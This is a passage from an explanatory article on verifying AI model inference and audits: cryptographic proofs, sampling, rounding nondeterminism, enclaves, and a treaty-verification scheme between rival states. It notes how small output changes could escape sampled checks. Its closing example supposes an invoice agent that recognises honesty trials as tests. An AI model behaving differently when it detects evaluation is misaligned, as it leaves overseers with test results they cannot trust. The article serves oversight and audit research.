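| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | One inference |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | One token by default |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

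Unlike FlashProve's proofs, Sable's don't hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

Proving is still slow and expensive. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it proves and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A provider with a billion users couldn't easily afford that for every reply, but proving 3,000 audit trials of that length would cost about $190.

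### When the proof covers a slightly different model

Rounding can make proofs about trained networks wrong, and it also makes it harder to check which system is running, because its effect depends on the order of the calculations. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds to 100,000,000, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Servers can change the order from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can give different answers to the same question even when set to always pick the likeliest token. An auditor who runs the model again to check a reply may therefore get a different one.

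FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's does at 7% to 9% of positions. The company therefore has to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor has to test it. Testing the original would leave the same gap as testing an uncompressed model.

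Song proposes leaving the production model unchanged and proving that random samples of its calculation are correct to within rounding error. By default, though, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers that run something cheaper, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. The check could therefore miss someone who changes one account number in a reply, which requires replacing only a few tokens.

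Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also use sampling in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The provider commits to every intermediate number and reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove an inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. The sampling method gives less certainty, because it can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

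The methods leave the auditor with different things to trust:

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave and attestation | The hardware maker, its firmware and sometimes the cloud company | A hardware flaw could let the machine's owner cheat |
| Full cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the checking program | High cost, and it covers a whole-number version of the model |
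| Proof of random samples | The same, and that the samples are truly random | Small changes can escape |
| Running the model again | Whoever has the weights and repeats the calculation | Rounding can change the answer |

### Verification between rival states

Rival governments may have no hardware maker that they both trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way for countries such as the United States and China to verify an AI agreement without such a maker. The agreement might, for example, permit only approved models to run. Cankaya doubts that either country could prove to the other that its chips had not been tampered with. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only its chemical composition, an alteration that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

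The proposed system would work as follows:

1. Devices on a data centre's network cables calculate hashes of all the traffic. The verifying country receives the hashes, while the traffic itself stays in the data centre.
2. The verifying country later picks some hashes at random. The inspected country has to bring the matching data into an isolated testing area inside the data centre, and any substitute would have the wrong hash.
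3. Each country's own computer repeats the calculation there and checks whether the agreement permitted it.
4. If the computers agree, a minimal result leaves the area. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Each country trusts only its own computers. The parts both must trust are simple optical components, such as fused glass fibres that split a signal, which inspectors from either side can examine under a microscope.

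Random checks work well against large-scale cheating. If inspectors sample one calculation in 1,000 and can recognise a forbidden one, they have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one of 5,000 forbidden calculations, but only a 1% chance if there are ten. Random checks could therefore deter a secret training run much better than a few dangerous requests.

Cankaya's proposal is a working draft. It leaves open the difficult questions of how inspectors would distinguish cheating from a technical fault and what the countries would agree to do next. The system covers only data centres with the monitoring devices installed, so the agreement would need another way to find secret data centres.

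### A local claim about a test

Together, these methods can let an outsider check one useful claim locally, that a particular test was run on a particular model and gave a particular result. The outsider needs the hashes, a small checking program, and either a cryptographic proof or an attestation from hardware the outsider trusts, but doesn't have to trust the developer or understand the model. The claim is about what the system executed, and *Toward High-Assurance AI* distinguishes such claims from claims about a system's properties and about safety in the real world.

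The claim can be true even if the test is poor. A developer could also publicise only its best result. In Attestable Audits, each enclave publishes an attestation before it receives a model, so an abandoned run would leave an unfinished entry in the log. That entry wouldn't identify the model, so the auditor would have to ask the developer about it.

Suppose the invoice agent passes 3,000 honesty trials in an enclave, and a researcher later finds that the agent could tell they were tests. The attested score is still genuine, but it is much weaker evidence of honesty. The developer can't claim that the trials used a different model or different questions, because the published hashes identify both.
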